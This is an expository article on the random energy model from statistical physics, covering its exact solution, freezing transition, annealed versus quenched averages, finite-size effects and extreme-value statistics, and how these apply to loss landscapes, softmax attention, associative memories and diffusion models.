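# Random energy models and the energy landscapes of learning systems

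## What a random energy model is and when it is used

A random energy model (REM) describes a system with a huge number of possible states by giving each state an energy drawn at random, independently of the others. The physicist Bernard Derrida introduced the model in 1980 as a drastic simplification of certain disordered magnets and solved it exactly. It remains a standard example in physics, and *Top Singular Value in Sum-Products of Random Matrices* (2026) lists it among the field's "canonical models".

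Machine learning researchers use the random energy model because a learning system also has an enormous number of states, each scored by a single number such as a loss, log-probability, similarity or distance. The model is useful when the system is large and the scores look random enough, and most of the difficulty is in judging whether they are random enough. Researchers can then calculate how good the best states are, how many others come close, and whether a few of them outweigh all the rest.

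### A system with eight configurations

Three binary variables, each 0 or 1, have 2^3 = 8 configurations, where a configuration is one complete setting of all the variables, such as 101. In general, n binary variables have 2^n configurations. Each configuration has an energy, a number that scores it, and lower is better. If the goal is to maximise an objective, the energy can be minus that objective. The energies below are made up.

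| Configuration | Energy | Probability at β = 0.5 | Probability at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | −2 | 0.283 | 0.762 |
| 001 | −1 | 0.172 | 0.103 |
| 100 | −1 | 0.172 | 0.103 |
| 010 | 0 | 0.104 | 0.014 |
| 111 | 0 | 0.104 | 0.014 |
| 000 | 1 | 0.063 | 0.002 |
| 110 | 1 | 0.063 | 0.002 |
| 011 | 2 | 0.038 | 0.0003 |

The probabilities follow the Boltzmann distribution, in which a configuration of energy E has probability exp(−βE)/Z. The inverse temperature is β, so β = 0.5 is hot and β = 2 is cold, and a larger β favours low energies more strongly. The partition function Z is the sum of exp(−βE) over all configurations, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 2, configuration 101 contributes e^4 ≈ 54.6 to the sum, the two configurations at −1 contribute about 7.4 each, and the other five contribute 2.3 in total. So Z ≈ 71.7, and 101 has probability 54.6/71.7 ≈ 0.76.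 At β = 0.5, Z ≈ 9.6 and the probability of 101 falls to 0.28.

In physics, this formula describes a small system that exchanges energy with large surroundings. Merhav (2010), in *Information Theory and Statistical Physics*, derives it that way, and also by showing that the Boltzmann distribution is the most spread out of all distributions with a given average energy. The second derivation doesn't require any surroundings, so it is more useful for learning systems, which are rarely in contact with a heat bath. Only differences in energy affect the probabilities, because adding the same constant to all eight energies multiplies every term of Z by the same factor.

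The density of states is the number of configurations near each energy. Here it runs 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 from the lowest energy to the highest. Its logarithm is the entropy at that energy, so the entropy is 0 at energy −2 and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 at energy −1. Entropy matters because several configurations at a higher energy can together be more probable than one at a lower energy. At β = 0.5 the two configurations at −1 have a joint probability of 0.344, compared with 0.283 for the single configuration at −2. At β = 2 the pair has a probability of 0.206 and the single configuration has 0.762. With 2^n configurations instead of eight, the model's behavior depends almost entirely on this trade-off between how low an energy is and how many configurations have it.

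The free energy, F = −(ln Z)/β, expresses the balance in one number. It equals the average energy minus the temperature (1/β) times the entropy of the whole distribution. In the example, F is −4.52 at β = 0.5 and −2.14 at β = 2, where it is close to the lowest energy. The entropy is 1.91 at β = 0.5 and 0.82 at β = 2, and its exponential gives the effective number of configurations, about 6.7 and 2.3. Merhav shows that in large systems this entropy agrees with the logarithm of the density of states at the typical energy, so "entropy" can refer to either. Physicists put so much effort into ln Z because the other quantities can be derived from it. Its slope in β is minus the average energy, and its second derivative is the variance of the energy.

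### Two layers of randomness

In a disordered system, the energies are drawn at random once and stay fixed while the system moves among its configurations. Physicists call the fixed draw the disorder, or say that the energies are "quenched". Merhav distinguishes two layers of randomness. The first is the draw of the parameters, which happens once, and the second is the configuration given those parameters, which keeps changing. A training set is a natural example of the first layer, and the state of a network on a particular input is an example of the second.

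Z now varies from draw to draw, and averaging Z can give a very different result from averaging ln Z. Suppose that 99 draws in 100 give the energies in the table, and that in the hundredth the lowest energy is −6 instead of −2. At β = 2, the ordinary draws have Z ≈ 71.7 and the rare one has Z ≈ 163,000. The average of Z is about 1,700, and the logarithm of that average is 7.44, far above the 4.27 of an ordinary draw. The average of ln Z is 4.35, so it describes a typical system much better.

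The quantity to calculate is therefore the average of ln Z. In a large system, this average also describes the draw at hand, because the free energy per variable hardly changes from one draw to the next. *The Random Energy Model* (Malatesta, 2025) discusses this property, which is usually called self-averaging. However, the average of Z is nearly always easier to calculate than the average of ln Z.

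### Spin glasses, and why Derrida wanted a solvable one

A spin glass is a magnetic material whose atomic magnets, or spins, freeze at low temperature into directions with no regular pattern. Iron diluted in gold is a classic example. In 1972, experimenters unexpectedly found that its response to a magnetic field peaks sharply at a well-defined temperature. In an ordinary ferromagnet, every interacting pair of spins has lower energy when the two point the same way, so the energy is lowest when all the spins align. In a spin glass, some pairs have lower energy when aligned and others when opposed, at random, and usually no configuration gives every pair its lower energy. For example, if three spins all have lower energy when opposed to each other, two of them must still point the same way. Physicists call this conflict frustration. It gives a spin glass many very different configurations with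 fairly low energy.

Derrida and Mottishaw (2024), in *Generalizations of Parisi's replica symmetry breaking and overlaps in random energy models*, recount how Edwards and Anderson introduced the replica method in 1975, and how Sherrington and Kirkpatrick soon applied it to a model in which every spin interacts with every other. The method uses the identity ln Z = lim (Z^m − 1)/m as m goes to 0. One averages Z^m for whole numbers m, which amounts to studying m copies of the system with the same disorder, and then extrapolates to m = 0. For the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, the method gave a negative entropy at low temperature, which is impossible because entropy is the logarithm of a count that is at least one.

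Giorgio Parisi found the right answer in 1979, using matrices of non-integer size and exchanging maxima for minima. It took some years for anyone to understand what the solution meant physically, and longer for mathematicians to prove it. Charbonneau (2022), in *From the replica trick to the replica symmetry breaking technique*, treats this as an example of the tension in theoretical physics between methods that work and methods that are rigorous. So in 1980, even a crude model with a spin-glass transition was useful if it could be solved without replicas.

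### The definition

Derrida (1980), in *The Random Energy Model*, defined the model by three properties. Stated for n binary variables:

- The system has 2^n energy levels, one per configuration.
- Each energy is a Gaussian random number with mean 0 and variance n/2, so its probability density is exp(−E²/n)/√(πn).
- The energies are independent.

Derrida published the detailed calculation in 1981. The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model already has the first two properties. The third property makes the REM solvable, and Derrida described it from the start as a "crude approximation".

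The REM's assumption that energies are independent is a crude simplification. *The Quantum Adiabatic Algorithm applied to random optimization problems* (2012) points out that the number of independent couplings in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model grows only as n². Fifty spins have 1,225 pairs but about 10^15 configurations, so the energies cannot all be independent. Two configurations that differ in one spin also have nearly the same energy, whereas flipping one variable in the REM gives a new, independent random energy. *Replica and Glasses* notes that the energy is usually written as an explicit function of the configuration, but the REM has only a list of random values. The REM is still connected to real interactions, as the limit of a family of magnet models in which ever larger groups of spins interact together.

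The number of energies and their variance are deliberately scaled with n. According to *Replica solution of the Random Energy Model* (2011), having 2^n energies imitates n two-valued spins and makes the free energy grow in proportion to n, as it does in a real material. A variance proportional to n makes the extreme energies grow in proportion to n too. *Theory and Experiments for Disordered Elastic Manifolds, Depinning, Avalanches, and Sandpiles* (2021) shows one sample with n = 23, or 8,388,608 energies, in which the lowest was −0.774 per variable and the highest 0.838. The standard deviation per variable at that size is only 0.15, so these extremes, which are the model's main subject, lie far out in the tails of the Gaussian.

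In the REM, each term exp(−βE) in Z has average exp(nβ²/4), and there are 2^n terms, so the logarithm of the average, ln⟨Z⟩, is n(ln 2 + β²/4). Derrida and Mottishaw give the average of ln Z, which agrees with ln⟨Z⟩ to leading order in n only up to β = 2√(ln 2) ≈ 1.67. This is the freezing transition, beyond which a few of the lowest energies carry almost all the probability. *The probability distribution of the partition function of the random energy model* (Gardner and Derrida, 1989) explains why the two differ at lower temperatures. In nearly every draw, ln Z stays within a distance of its average that does not grow with n, but in exceedingly rare draws it exceeds that average by an amount proportional to n. Those draws control the average of Z, as the one draw in a hundred did on a smaller scale in the earlier example. Correcting ln⟨Z⟩ term by term does not help, because the series of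 corrections diverges at every temperature, as Derrida found.

Authors use different variances for the energies. Malatesta uses nJ, which matches the convention here at J = 1/2. Bovier and Kurkova, in *Rigorous results on some simple spin glass models*, use n, so multiplying their inverse temperatures by √2 converts them to the convention here. For example, their critical value √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18 becomes 1.67.

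Bovier and Kurkova call the REM "the ultimate toy model of a disordered system" but also "physically quite unrealistic". Still, Derrida used it as an approximation to estimate the lowest energies of spin glasses with short-range interactions, and came within 10% of the true values. That is closer than one might expect from a model that discards all the interactions, and it suggests that some quantities depend mainly on the number and spread of the energies.

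### What "energy" means in a learning system

Parisi (2023) lists optimisation, constraint satisfaction and neural networks among the topics connected with this line of physics. In work on learning systems, "energy" has at least four meanings, and a result that holds for one can make no sense for another.

The most obvious candidate for the energy is the training loss. A configuration is then a complete setting of the network's weights, and the training data supply the disorder. The model can be used to estimate how low the loss can go and how many settings of the weights exist near that minimum. β may represent the amount of noise in training, or it may only be a way to weight low-loss settings more heavily than high-loss ones.

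A random energy model can also describe the states inside a trained network, with the weights held fixed. One records how often each pattern of active and inactive hidden units occurs and defines the pattern's energy as minus the logarithm of its probability. For any network, the Boltzmann distribution at β = 1 then reproduces the recorded frequencies by definition, with Z = 1. The model adds the claim that these energies are distributed like independent random draws. The interesting question is whether the network's own distribution is above or below the freezing temperature.

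In an associative memory, which retrieves a stored pattern from a partial or noisy query, the energy of a stored pattern is minus its similarity to the query. The stored patterns take the place of configurations, and the designer chooses how many there are, so the number need not be 2^n. The Boltzmann probabilities are exactly the softmax weights that attention layers in language models compute from their scores, and Z is the softmax denominator. The main questions are whether the correct pattern's term in Z, the signal term, outweighs the random sum of all the others, and how many patterns the memory can hold before it no longer does.

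The fourth meaning comes from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. A given noisy image could have come from any of the training images. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² per pixel, and every training image was equally likely beforehand, the probability of each is proportional to exp(−d²/(2σ²)), where d is its distance from the noisy image. So the squared distance is the energy and β = 1/(2σ²). As the noise shrinks, β rises, until a single training image holds nearly all the probability and a perfect denoiser would return it. The question is at what noise level that happens. A single dominant term in Z is desirable in a memory, provided it is the correct one, but undesirable when the goal is to generate a new image.

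### Building a model, and two ways to misuse it

The steps are much the same in all four cases. The modeller first decides what counts as a configuration, how many there are, what the energy is, and which part of the problem makes it random. The modeller then works out the distribution of the energies, especially its low tail, which contains the best configurations. Multiplying the number of configurations by the probability of each energy gives the expected density of states. Below the energy at which this expected number drops below one, there are typically no configurations. Comparing entropy with energy at the β of interest then shows whether the probability is spread over many configurations or concentrated on a few. If one configuration is special, the modeller adds its signal term and compares it with the sum of the rest. The modeller then tests the independence assumption, usually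 by measuring how strongly the energies of similar configurations are correlated. Claims about how hard the good configurations are to find need a separate argument.

Neighbouring configurations in a REM have unrelated energies, so the model has no slopes for gradient descent to follow. The loss of a real network changes smoothly with its weights, which is why training works. It is therefore a mistake, though a common one, to read a REM as a literal picture of a loss surface. A REM may still get the number of good settings roughly right, as it did for the lowest energies of some magnets, but it cannot show how those settings lie relative to one another.

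The other mistake is to treat a result about equilibrium as a result about training. The Boltzmann distribution describes the fraction of time a system spends in each configuration over a very long run, but not how long that run must be. If the energies are independent, finding the lowest one means checking every configuration, about 10^15 of them for 50 variables. A cold system can therefore have most of its equilibrium probability on a few very low-energy configurations that a training run of any practical length never finds.

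## Solving the basic model by counting states

The basic model has 2^n independent Gaussian energies of variance n/2. Derrida solved it by counting the configurations near each energy and then finding which energies contribute most to the partition function Z. Later work on memories, optimisers and diffusion models repeats this calculation with other energies.

### How many configurations have a given energy

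Write the energy as ne, so that e is the energy per variable. One configuration has probability density exp(−ne²)/√(πn) at that energy, and there are 2^n = exp(n ln 2) configurations. The expected number in an energy window of fixed width is therefore roughly

exp(n[ln 2 − e²]).

This leaves out the width of the window and the factor 1/√(πn), because neither changes exponentially with n. The expected number grows exponentially with n when e² is below ln 2 and shrinks exponentially when e² is above it. The boundary is at e = ±√(ln 2) ≈ ±0.833, so the lowest energy should be near −n√(ln 2).

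The expected number of configurations in a window is an average over draws, and a typical draw can differ from it. The probability that a window contains any configuration is at most the expected number, by Markov's inequality, so windows beyond the boundary are almost always empty. Inside the boundary, independence makes the variance of the count no larger than its mean. A window with an expected 1,500 configurations typically holds 1,500 give or take 39, and the relative error shrinks exponentially as n grows.

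Kistler (2014), in *Derrida's random energy models*, proves the result with this comparison of mean and variance, which requires the energies to be independent. Kistler also treats a model in which groups of configurations share part of their energy. In that model, well before the boundary, the variance of the plain count becomes too large for the comparison to work.

The entropy per variable is therefore

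s(e) = ln 2 − e², for e between −√(ln 2) and √(ln 2).

With n = 20 there are 1,048,576 configurations, and each energy has a standard deviation of √10 ≈ 3.16. The leading-order estimate of the minimum is −20 × 0.833 = −16.65. The exact Gaussian tail gives the following expected numbers.

| Energy | Expected number of configurations at or below it |
|---|---|
| −10 | 821 |
| −12 | 77 |
| −14 | 5.0 |
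| −15 | 1.1 |
| −16 | 0.22 |
| −16.65 | 0.073 |
| −20 | 0.00013 |

The expected number of states at or below a given energy passes one near −15.1, and only about 7% of draws contain an energy as low as the leading-order estimate of −16.65. The estimate gives the correct growth of the minimum with n, but it is noticeably too low at this size.

### From the count to the free energy

Grouping the terms of Z by energy turns it into a sum of exp(n[s(e) − βe]) over the allowed values of e. For large n, almost all of this sum comes from values of e near the one that maximizes s(e) − βe. Setting the derivative −2e − β to zero gives e = −β/2, so the energy falls steadily as β rises.

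This solution reaches the edge of the spectrum, −√(ln 2), at the critical value β_c = 2√(ln 2) ≈ 1.67. For larger β, the formula −β/2 gives energies where there are no configurations, so the maximum stays at the edge.

| Per variable | β below β_c | β above β_c |
|---|---|---|
| ln Z | ln 2 + β²/4 | β√(ln 2) |
| Free energy | −(ln 2)/β − β/4 | −√(ln 2) |
| Average energy | −β/2 | −√(ln 2) |
| Entropy | ln 2 − β²/4 | 0 |

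Malatesta draws the same result geometrically. The graph of s(e) against e is an upside-down parabola that peaks at height ln 2 at e = 0 and meets the horizontal axis at e = ±√(ln 2). A straight line of slope β is lowered from above until it touches the curve. The point of contact gives the system's energy and entropy, and the line crosses the horizontal axis at the free energy. At high temperature, β is small and the line touches the curve near the top. As β increases, the contact point slides down the left side, reaching the curve's left endpoint on the axis at β = β_c. Steeper lines pivot about this endpoint, so the free energy stays at −√(ln 2).

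The free energy and its first derivative are continuous at β_c, but the second derivative jumps. The variance of the energy within a single draw falls from n/2 to an amount that does not grow with n.

When the entropy per variable is zero, the number of configurations sharing the probability no longer grows exponentially, but it can still be more than one. A more precise measure is Y, the probability that two independent draws from the Boltzmann distribution give the same configuration. Levien and GrandPre (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Learning Driven by Extremal Data*, use Y to analyse a regression problem in which a softmax has to pick one item out of a large set. In the convention here, the average energy per variable is −(β/2)(1 − Y), with Y averaged over draws of the energies. Below β_c the energy is −β/2, so Y is zero. Above β_c the energy stays at −√(ln 2), so Y = 1 − β_c/β. At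 β = 2, Y is only 0.17, so several configurations still share the probability. Y reaches one half at β = 2β_c ≈ 3.33.

### Why averaging the partition function fails

Physicists call ln⟨Z⟩ = n(ln 2 + β²/4) the annealed result, and they call the average of ln Z the quenched result. The two agree up to β_c, and beyond it the annealed result is too large by n(β − β_c)²/4.

At n = 20 and β = 2, the excess comes from rare draws that contain a very low energy. Weighting the Gaussian density by exp(−βE) moves its centre to −βn/2 = −20, so half of ⟨Z⟩ comes from energies below −20. Only about one draw in 7,500 contains such an energy. When one does, that energy alone contributes at least e^40 ≈ 2.4 × 10^17 to Z, whereas the whole of Z is about 10^14 in an ordinary draw. At n = 100 and the same β, the corresponding draws occur about once in 10^15. A simulation that estimated ⟨Z⟩ from a few thousand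 draws would usually miss them and give too low a value, so it would not reproduce the annealed formula.

Gardner and Derrida worked out the shape of the tail responsible. Beyond β_c, the probability that Z exceeds its typical value by a large factor x falls as x^(−β_c/β). Because β_c/β is less than one, Z would have an infinite mean without a cutoff to this power law. The cutoff comes only when ln Z exceeds its typical value by an amount proportional to n.

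The error is easy to overlook in the free energy. At β = 2 the annealed free energy is −0.847 per variable and the correct one is −0.833, a difference of less than 2%. The entropy is a much better check, because the annealed formula, ln 2 − β²/4, gives an impossible value of −0.31 at β = 2. In the geometric picture, the annealed calculation extends the parabola below the horizontal axis, and the line touches it there.

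The annealed free energy must be wrong where its entropy is negative, but it can also be wrong where its entropy is positive. In *Fluctuations of the free energy in the REM*, Bovier, Kurkova and Löwe cite a proof by Comets that this happens in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model. The REM is unusual because its annealed free energy stays correct down to the temperature at which the entropy reaches zero.

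A common test of an annealed calculation, which checks whether the average of Z² is close to the square of the average of Z, is too strict here. Gardner and Derrida's results for the moments imply that rare draws begin to dominate the average of Z² at β_c/√2 ≈ 1.18, but the average of Z only at β_c ≈ 1.67. Between these two values the test fails, although ln⟨Z⟩ is still correct to leading order. Counting configurations energy by energy avoids the problem because it excludes the empty part of the spectrum.

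The same difficulty arises wherever a quantity grows exponentially with the size of the system. *High-dimensional random landscapes* (Ros, 2025) describes it for the number of local minima of a random function, where the average number can reflect rare landscapes and the typical number is harder to calculate. In diffusion models, the average is over possible training sets, and *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) distinguishes the annealed energy from the actual energy for the same reason.

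### Finite systems and small simulations

To estimate the typical minimum more accurately, one has to restore the factor 1/√(πn). Near the edge, the expected density of levels grows by a factor of about exp(β_c) per unit of energy, so the expected number below an energy is the density there divided by β_c. Setting that number to one gives

E_min ≈ −n√(ln 2) + ln(4πn ln 2)/(4√(ln 2)).

For n = 20 the second term is 1.55, so the estimate is −15.10. This is the most likely value of the minimum. The average minimum is slightly lower, about −15.4, because the distribution has a longer tail towards low energies. Kistler derives the correction by a similar matching argument but keeps only the part that grows with n, which is enough for a limit theorem. Using only that part would give an estimate of −15.75, so the constant inside the logarithm matters at n = 20.

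The correction is small compared with n, but it disappears very slowly relative to the cost of a simulation.

| n | Number of configurations | Typical minimum per variable | Shortfall from −0.833 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 × 10^6 | −0.755 | 9.3% |
| 30 | 1.1 × 10^9 | −0.777 | 6.7% |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | −0.812 | 2.4% |
| 280 | 1.9 × 10^84 | −0.824 | 1.0% |

Going from 20 to 30 variables multiplies the work by 1,024 and removes less than a third of the discrepancy. No enumeration will get within 1% of the limit. A simulated minimum 5–10% short of −0.833 is therefore no evidence against the model, and a close match at n = 20 would be more suspicious. In the n = 23 sample from *Theory and Experiments for Disordered Elastic Manifolds, Depinning, Avalanches, and Sandpiles*, the minimum of −0.774 per variable is close to the corrected estimate of −0.763, while the maximum of 0.838 exceeds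 even the leading-order edge. About one draw in twenty has a maximum that high.

For the free energy beyond β_c, Derrida and Mottishaw (2022), in *The discrete random energy model and one step replica symmetry breaking*, give the average of ln Z up to terms that vanish for large n:

nβ√(ln 2) − (β/2β_c) ln(4πn ln 2) + (β/β_c) ln Γ(1 − β_c/β) + 0.577(β/β_c − 1),

where Γ is the gamma function. The third term grows without limit as β approaches β_c from above, so the formula shouldn't be used close to the transition. Malatesta simulated 30 draws at n = 18 and reports that they reproduce the limiting free energy curve and its transition. On the cold side the agreement can only be approximate. At β = 3 the formula gives −0.78 per variable for that size, compared with −0.83 in the limit.

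The same caution applies to learning problems, where the number of competing items can be small even when the number of dimensions is large. In one of Levien and GrandPre's simulations, the data had 150 dimensions and each set contained 1,808 items. Since 1,808 is about 2^10.8, this is equivalent to a REM with only about 11 binary variables, and the typical largest score is about 15% below its limiting value. They could still see the transitions in the training curves at moderate sizes, but they note that the limit is difficult to reach numerically. Their error estimate shrinks as (ln d)/d, where d is the number of dimensions, with a prefactor that diverges at the transitions.

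Small systems also look slightly more frozen than large ones. Derrida and Mottishaw (2014) calculated the first correction to Y in *Finite size corrections in the random energy model and the replica approach*. At n = 20 and β = 2β_c, it raises Y from 0.50 to about 0.54, because the lowest levels lie at −15.1 rather than −16.65. The density of levels rises less steeply at −15.1, so there are fewer competing levels just above the minimum.

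Derrida and Mottishaw did the 2014 calculation in a version of the model where the number of configurations fluctuates around 2^n and levels appear independently in each small interval of energy. The free energies of the two versions differ by an exponentially small amount. The fluctuating version is also useful for simulations, because one can generate the low-energy levels of a large system without listing the others.

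In their 2022 paper, Derrida and Mottishaw consider integer energies, each the sum of n variables equal to 0 or 1. Only the exponent changes in the leading-order calculation. If the energy density falls as exp(−nG(e)), the lowest energy is where G(e) = ln 2. But the part of ln Z that does not grow with n keeps oscillating as n increases, and so does Y. An objective that counts errors also has integer values, so a modeller who fits a smooth curve to its finite-size data could mistake these oscillations for noise.

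### What mathematicians have proved

In *On the Existence of Thermodynamics for the Random Energy Model*, Olivieri and Picco (1984) proved that (ln Z)/n for the REM converges to the two-branch formula at every β, both with probability one and on average. Eisele had previously proved convergence with probability one only up to β_c. Olivieri and Picco also showed that the probability of a fixed deviation in (ln Z)/n still falls exponentially with n beyond β_c, contrary to Eisele's conjecture.

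Olivieri and Picco also bounded the finite-size corrections. These are exponentially small below β_c and at most of order (ln n)/n from β_c onwards. Their upper and lower bounds agree with the coefficient of the logarithm that Derrida had calculated, and hold with probability approaching one. They could not prove the matching upper bound with probability one. A small simulation should therefore be very accurate above the critical temperature and visibly off below it, and this difference is not a sign of a bug.

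Bovier, Kurkova and Löwe determined how ln Z varies from draw to draw. Converted to variance n/2, their theorems distinguish these ranges:

- For β below β_c/2 ≈ 0.83, ln Z has Gaussian fluctuations of size exp(−(n/2)[ln 2 − β²/2]). At n = 20 and β = 0.5 that is about 0.003.
- Between β_c/2 and β_c the fluctuations are still exponentially small, but they are no longer Gaussian, because the extreme energies now determine them.
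- Above β_c, ln Z fluctuates by an amount that neither grows nor shrinks with n.

They interpret the change at β_c/2 as a failure of the central limit theorem and the one at β_c as a failure of the law of large numbers. For many applications, only the change at β_c matters. Levien and GrandPre point out that crossing β_c/2 changes the fluctuations of Z but not the limiting output of the softmax.

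At β = β_c, Z/⟨Z⟩ converges to 1/2 because the weighted Gaussian is centred at the edge of the spectrum. Half of ⟨Z⟩ therefore comes from energies beyond the edge, where a typical draw has no configurations.

*On the accuracy of the normal approximation for the free energy* (2012) treats deviations of the free energy somewhat larger than its typical fluctuations, and restates a theorem by Fedrigo, Flandoli and Morandin on exponentially rare deviations.

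### Converting between conventions

To convert a result to variance n/2, multiply the inverse temperature by the factor k in the table and divide the energy by k.

| Variance of each energy | Used by | Critical inverse temperature | Lowest energy per variable | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n/2 | Derrida and Mottishaw, 2022 | 2√(ln 2) ≈ 1.67 | −√(ln 2) ≈ −0.83 | 1 |
| nJ²/2 | Gardner and Derrida; Derrida and Mottishaw, 2014 | 2√(ln 2)/J | −J√(ln 2) | J |
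| n | Kistler; Olivieri and Picco; Bovier and colleagues | √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18 | −√(2 ln 2) ≈ −1.18 | √2 |
| nJ | Malatesta | √(2 ln 2/J) | −√(2J ln 2) | √(2J) |

Signs and normalisations also vary. Kistler looks for the maximum energy, which by symmetry is minus the minimum. Olivieri and Picco call (ln Z)/n the "free energy", without the factor −1/β, so the annealed value is above the quenched one in their convention and below it here. Bovier and colleagues define Z as an average over configurations instead of a sum, which lowers ln Z by n ln 2 and changes the formulas for both branches but not the Boltzmann probabilities.

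In learning problems the number of competing items is often not a power of two. When ln M is large, the lowest of M independent Gaussian energies with mean 0 and variance v is near −√(2v ln M), and the freezing transition is at β = √(2(ln M)/v). In Levien and GrandPre's problem the scores have variance d and ln M = αd, so the softmax freezes when its sharpness reaches √(2α).

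## Why the lowest energies follow an exponential law

Above β_c, a few configurations with energies near the minimum have almost all the probability, and the gaps between their energies determine how it is divided among them. Each energy is drawn from a Gaussian distribution, but near the minimum the density of levels grows exponentially with energy.

### A straight line at the edge of a parabola

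Let E₀ be the typical minimum, meaning the energy below which one configuration lies on average, and let x be the height above it. The expected density of configurations at height x is 2^n exp(−(E₀ + x)²/n)/√(πn). Expanding the square turns the logarithm of this density into

constant + (2|E₀|/n)x − x²/n.

Since |E₀| is close to n√(ln 2), the coefficient of x approaches β_c = 2√(ln 2) ≈ 1.67 as n grows. The quadratic term shrinks in proportion to 1/n at any fixed height x. So for large n, the density near the bottom is β_c exp(β_c x), and the expected number of configurations below height x is exp(β_c x).

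The lowest energies also follow an exponential law whenever the entropy is n times a smooth function s of the energy per variable. Raising the energy by x changes the energy per variable by only x/n, so the entropy changes by s′x plus a correction of order x²/n. In the basic model, the slope s′ at the edge is β_c, because the tangent line reaches the end of the parabola at that slope. This argument applies only to the bottom of the spectrum. Marsili (2019), in *The peculiar statistical mechanics of Optimal Learning Machines*, makes the much stronger assumption that the density is exponential across the whole spectrum.

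### The law of the minimum

The minimum lies above E₀ + x only if all 2^n draws do. Each draw falls below that energy with probability exp(β_c x)/2^n, so

P(minimum > E₀ + x) = (1 − exp(β_c x)/2^n)^(2^n) → exp(−exp(β_c x)).

This is the Gumbel distribution for a minimum. Its most likely value is x = 0, its mean is −0.577/β_c ≈ −0.35, and its standard deviation is 1.28/β_c ≈ 0.77. None of these depends on n. With 1,000 variables, the typical minimum is about −830, and its standard deviation is still only about 0.77.

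The other low levels follow from the same calculation. Each of a huge number of independent draws has a tiny chance of landing in a given energy window, so the number that land there has a Poisson distribution, and the counts in separate windows are independent. The low levels therefore form a Poisson process with density β_c exp(β_c x). In Kistler's short proof, independence reduces an average over all the levels to the 2^n-th power of a single factor, which differs from 1 by an amount of order 2^(−n). The power converges to an exponential, and the resulting formula identifies the Poisson process. *REM universality and Poisson-Dirichlet Gibbs weights for linear random energy* (Concetti and Franchini, 2026) proves the same limit without independence, for a strongly correlated model after randomly discarding most of its configurations.

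### Conditions on the tails

Majumdar, Pal and Schehr (2019), in *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables*, review the general theorem, which they attribute to Gnedenko. If the minimum of many independent draws from one distribution has a limiting law after shifting and rescaling, that law is one of three, and the low tail of the distribution determines which. The last two columns of the table follow from how the minimum of 2^n draws scales.

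| Low tail of the energies | Law of the minimum | Spacing of the lowest levels | Boltzmann distribution at fixed β, large n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded, thinner than any power | Gumbel | Independent of n in the REM | A few configurations dominate beyond β_c |
| Power law: P(energy < −y) falls as y^(−a) | Fréchet | Grows as 2^(n/a) | The lowest configuration dominates at every β > 0 |
| Lower bound, with P(within y of it) falling as y^a | Weibull | Shrinks as 2^(−n/a) | Exponentially many configurations share the probability |

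The exponential law can hold even when the energies have a lower bound, as long as the draws never come near it. Suppose a million classifiers guess at random on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the energy is the number of errors. This number cannot be negative, but it averages 500 with a standard deviation of 16, and the best classifier makes about 425 errors. Near that score, the number of classifiers grows by roughly a third with each additional error, much as in the Gumbel case. Because error counts are integers, the density consists of separate spikes whose heights follow an exponential curve.

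Within the Gumbel class, the slope of the log density depends on the tail exponent γ. Bouchaud and Mézard (1997), in *Universality Classes for Extreme Value Statistics*, calculate it for stretched exponential tails. If the chance of an energy below −y is exp(−y^γ), the minimum of M draws is near −(ln M)^(1/γ), and the slope there is γ(ln M)^(1−1/γ). With a million draws, the slope is 7.4 for γ = 2, 1 for γ = 1 and 0.04 for γ = 1/2. It increases with M when γ is above 1 and decreases when γ is below 1. In the REM, the slope stays constant because the variance of the energies grows with n.

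Bouchaud and Mézard also rescale the energies so that the freezing transition stays at a finite β_c for every γ. For γ below 1, the system jumps at the transition from the middle of the spectrum to the bottom, where the slope is only γβ_c. The slope at the bottom determines how unequally the configurations share the probability, so for these tails γβ_c must replace β_c in the formulas that follow.

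### Gaps between the lowest levels

The gaps are easiest to find after replacing each height x by t = exp(β_c x). The expected number of levels below t is then t, so the levels become random points with an average of one per unit length. Given the second-lowest point t₂, the lowest point t₁ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and t₂, so t₁/t₂ is uniform between 0 and 1. The gap between the two lowest energies is −ln(t₁/t₂)/β_c, which has an exponential distribution with mean 1/β_c ≈ 0.60.

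By the same argument, the gap between level k and level k + 1 is exponential with mean 1/(kβ_c), so the second gap averages 0.30 and the third 0.20. Schehr and Majumdar (2013), in *Exact record and order statistics of random walks via first-passage ideas*, derive this pattern for the whole Gumbel class. For uniformly distributed energies, they find that these gaps all have the same mean. For power-law energies, the chance that the first gap exceeds d falls only as d^(−a), so the mean first gap is infinite when a ≤ 1.

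### How the configurations share the probability

A level at t has Boltzmann weight exp(−βx) = t^(−β/β_c). The k-th point lies near t = k, so the sum of the weights behaves like the sum of k^(−β/β_c), which converges only if β exceeds β_c. *Statistical mechanics of mean-field disordered systems* (2023) contains a theorem that the Poisson weights have a finite sum exactly when β_c/β is between 0 and 1. At higher temperatures the sum diverges because levels far above the minimum dominate Z, and the exponential law does not describe those levels.

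Dividing each weight by the sum gives the share of probability that each configuration holds. The ranked shares follow the Poisson–Dirichlet distribution with parameter μ = β_c/β. *Exponential Random Energy Model* proves this in a few lines with a similar change of variable. Bouchaud and Mézard obtain the average distribution of the shares more directly. The weight z of one configuration has a power-law tail z^(−1−μ), and its share is w = z/(z + Z′), where Z′ is the sum of the other weights. Changing variables from z to w, they find that the expected density of configurations with share w is

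w^(−1−μ)(1 − w)^(μ−1)/(Γ(μ)Γ(1 − μ)).

The probability that two independent samples both pick a given configuration of share w is w². Integrating w² against this density gives the expected probability that the two samples are the same configuration, Y = 1 − μ = 1 − β_c/β, which agrees with the earlier derivation from the average energy.

At β = 2β_c ≈ 3.33, μ is 1/2 and the expected number of configurations with a share of the probability above w is (2/π)√((1 − w)/w). On average, 6.3 configurations hold more than 1% of the probability and 1.9 hold more than 10%. Only one configuration can hold more than half, and one does in 64% of draws. In 21% of draws, one holds more than 90%.

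The table shows how strongly the result depends on the first gap. All the later gaps are set to their averages.

| First gap | Share of the lowest level | Share of the second | Share of all others | Chance of a coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 1.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

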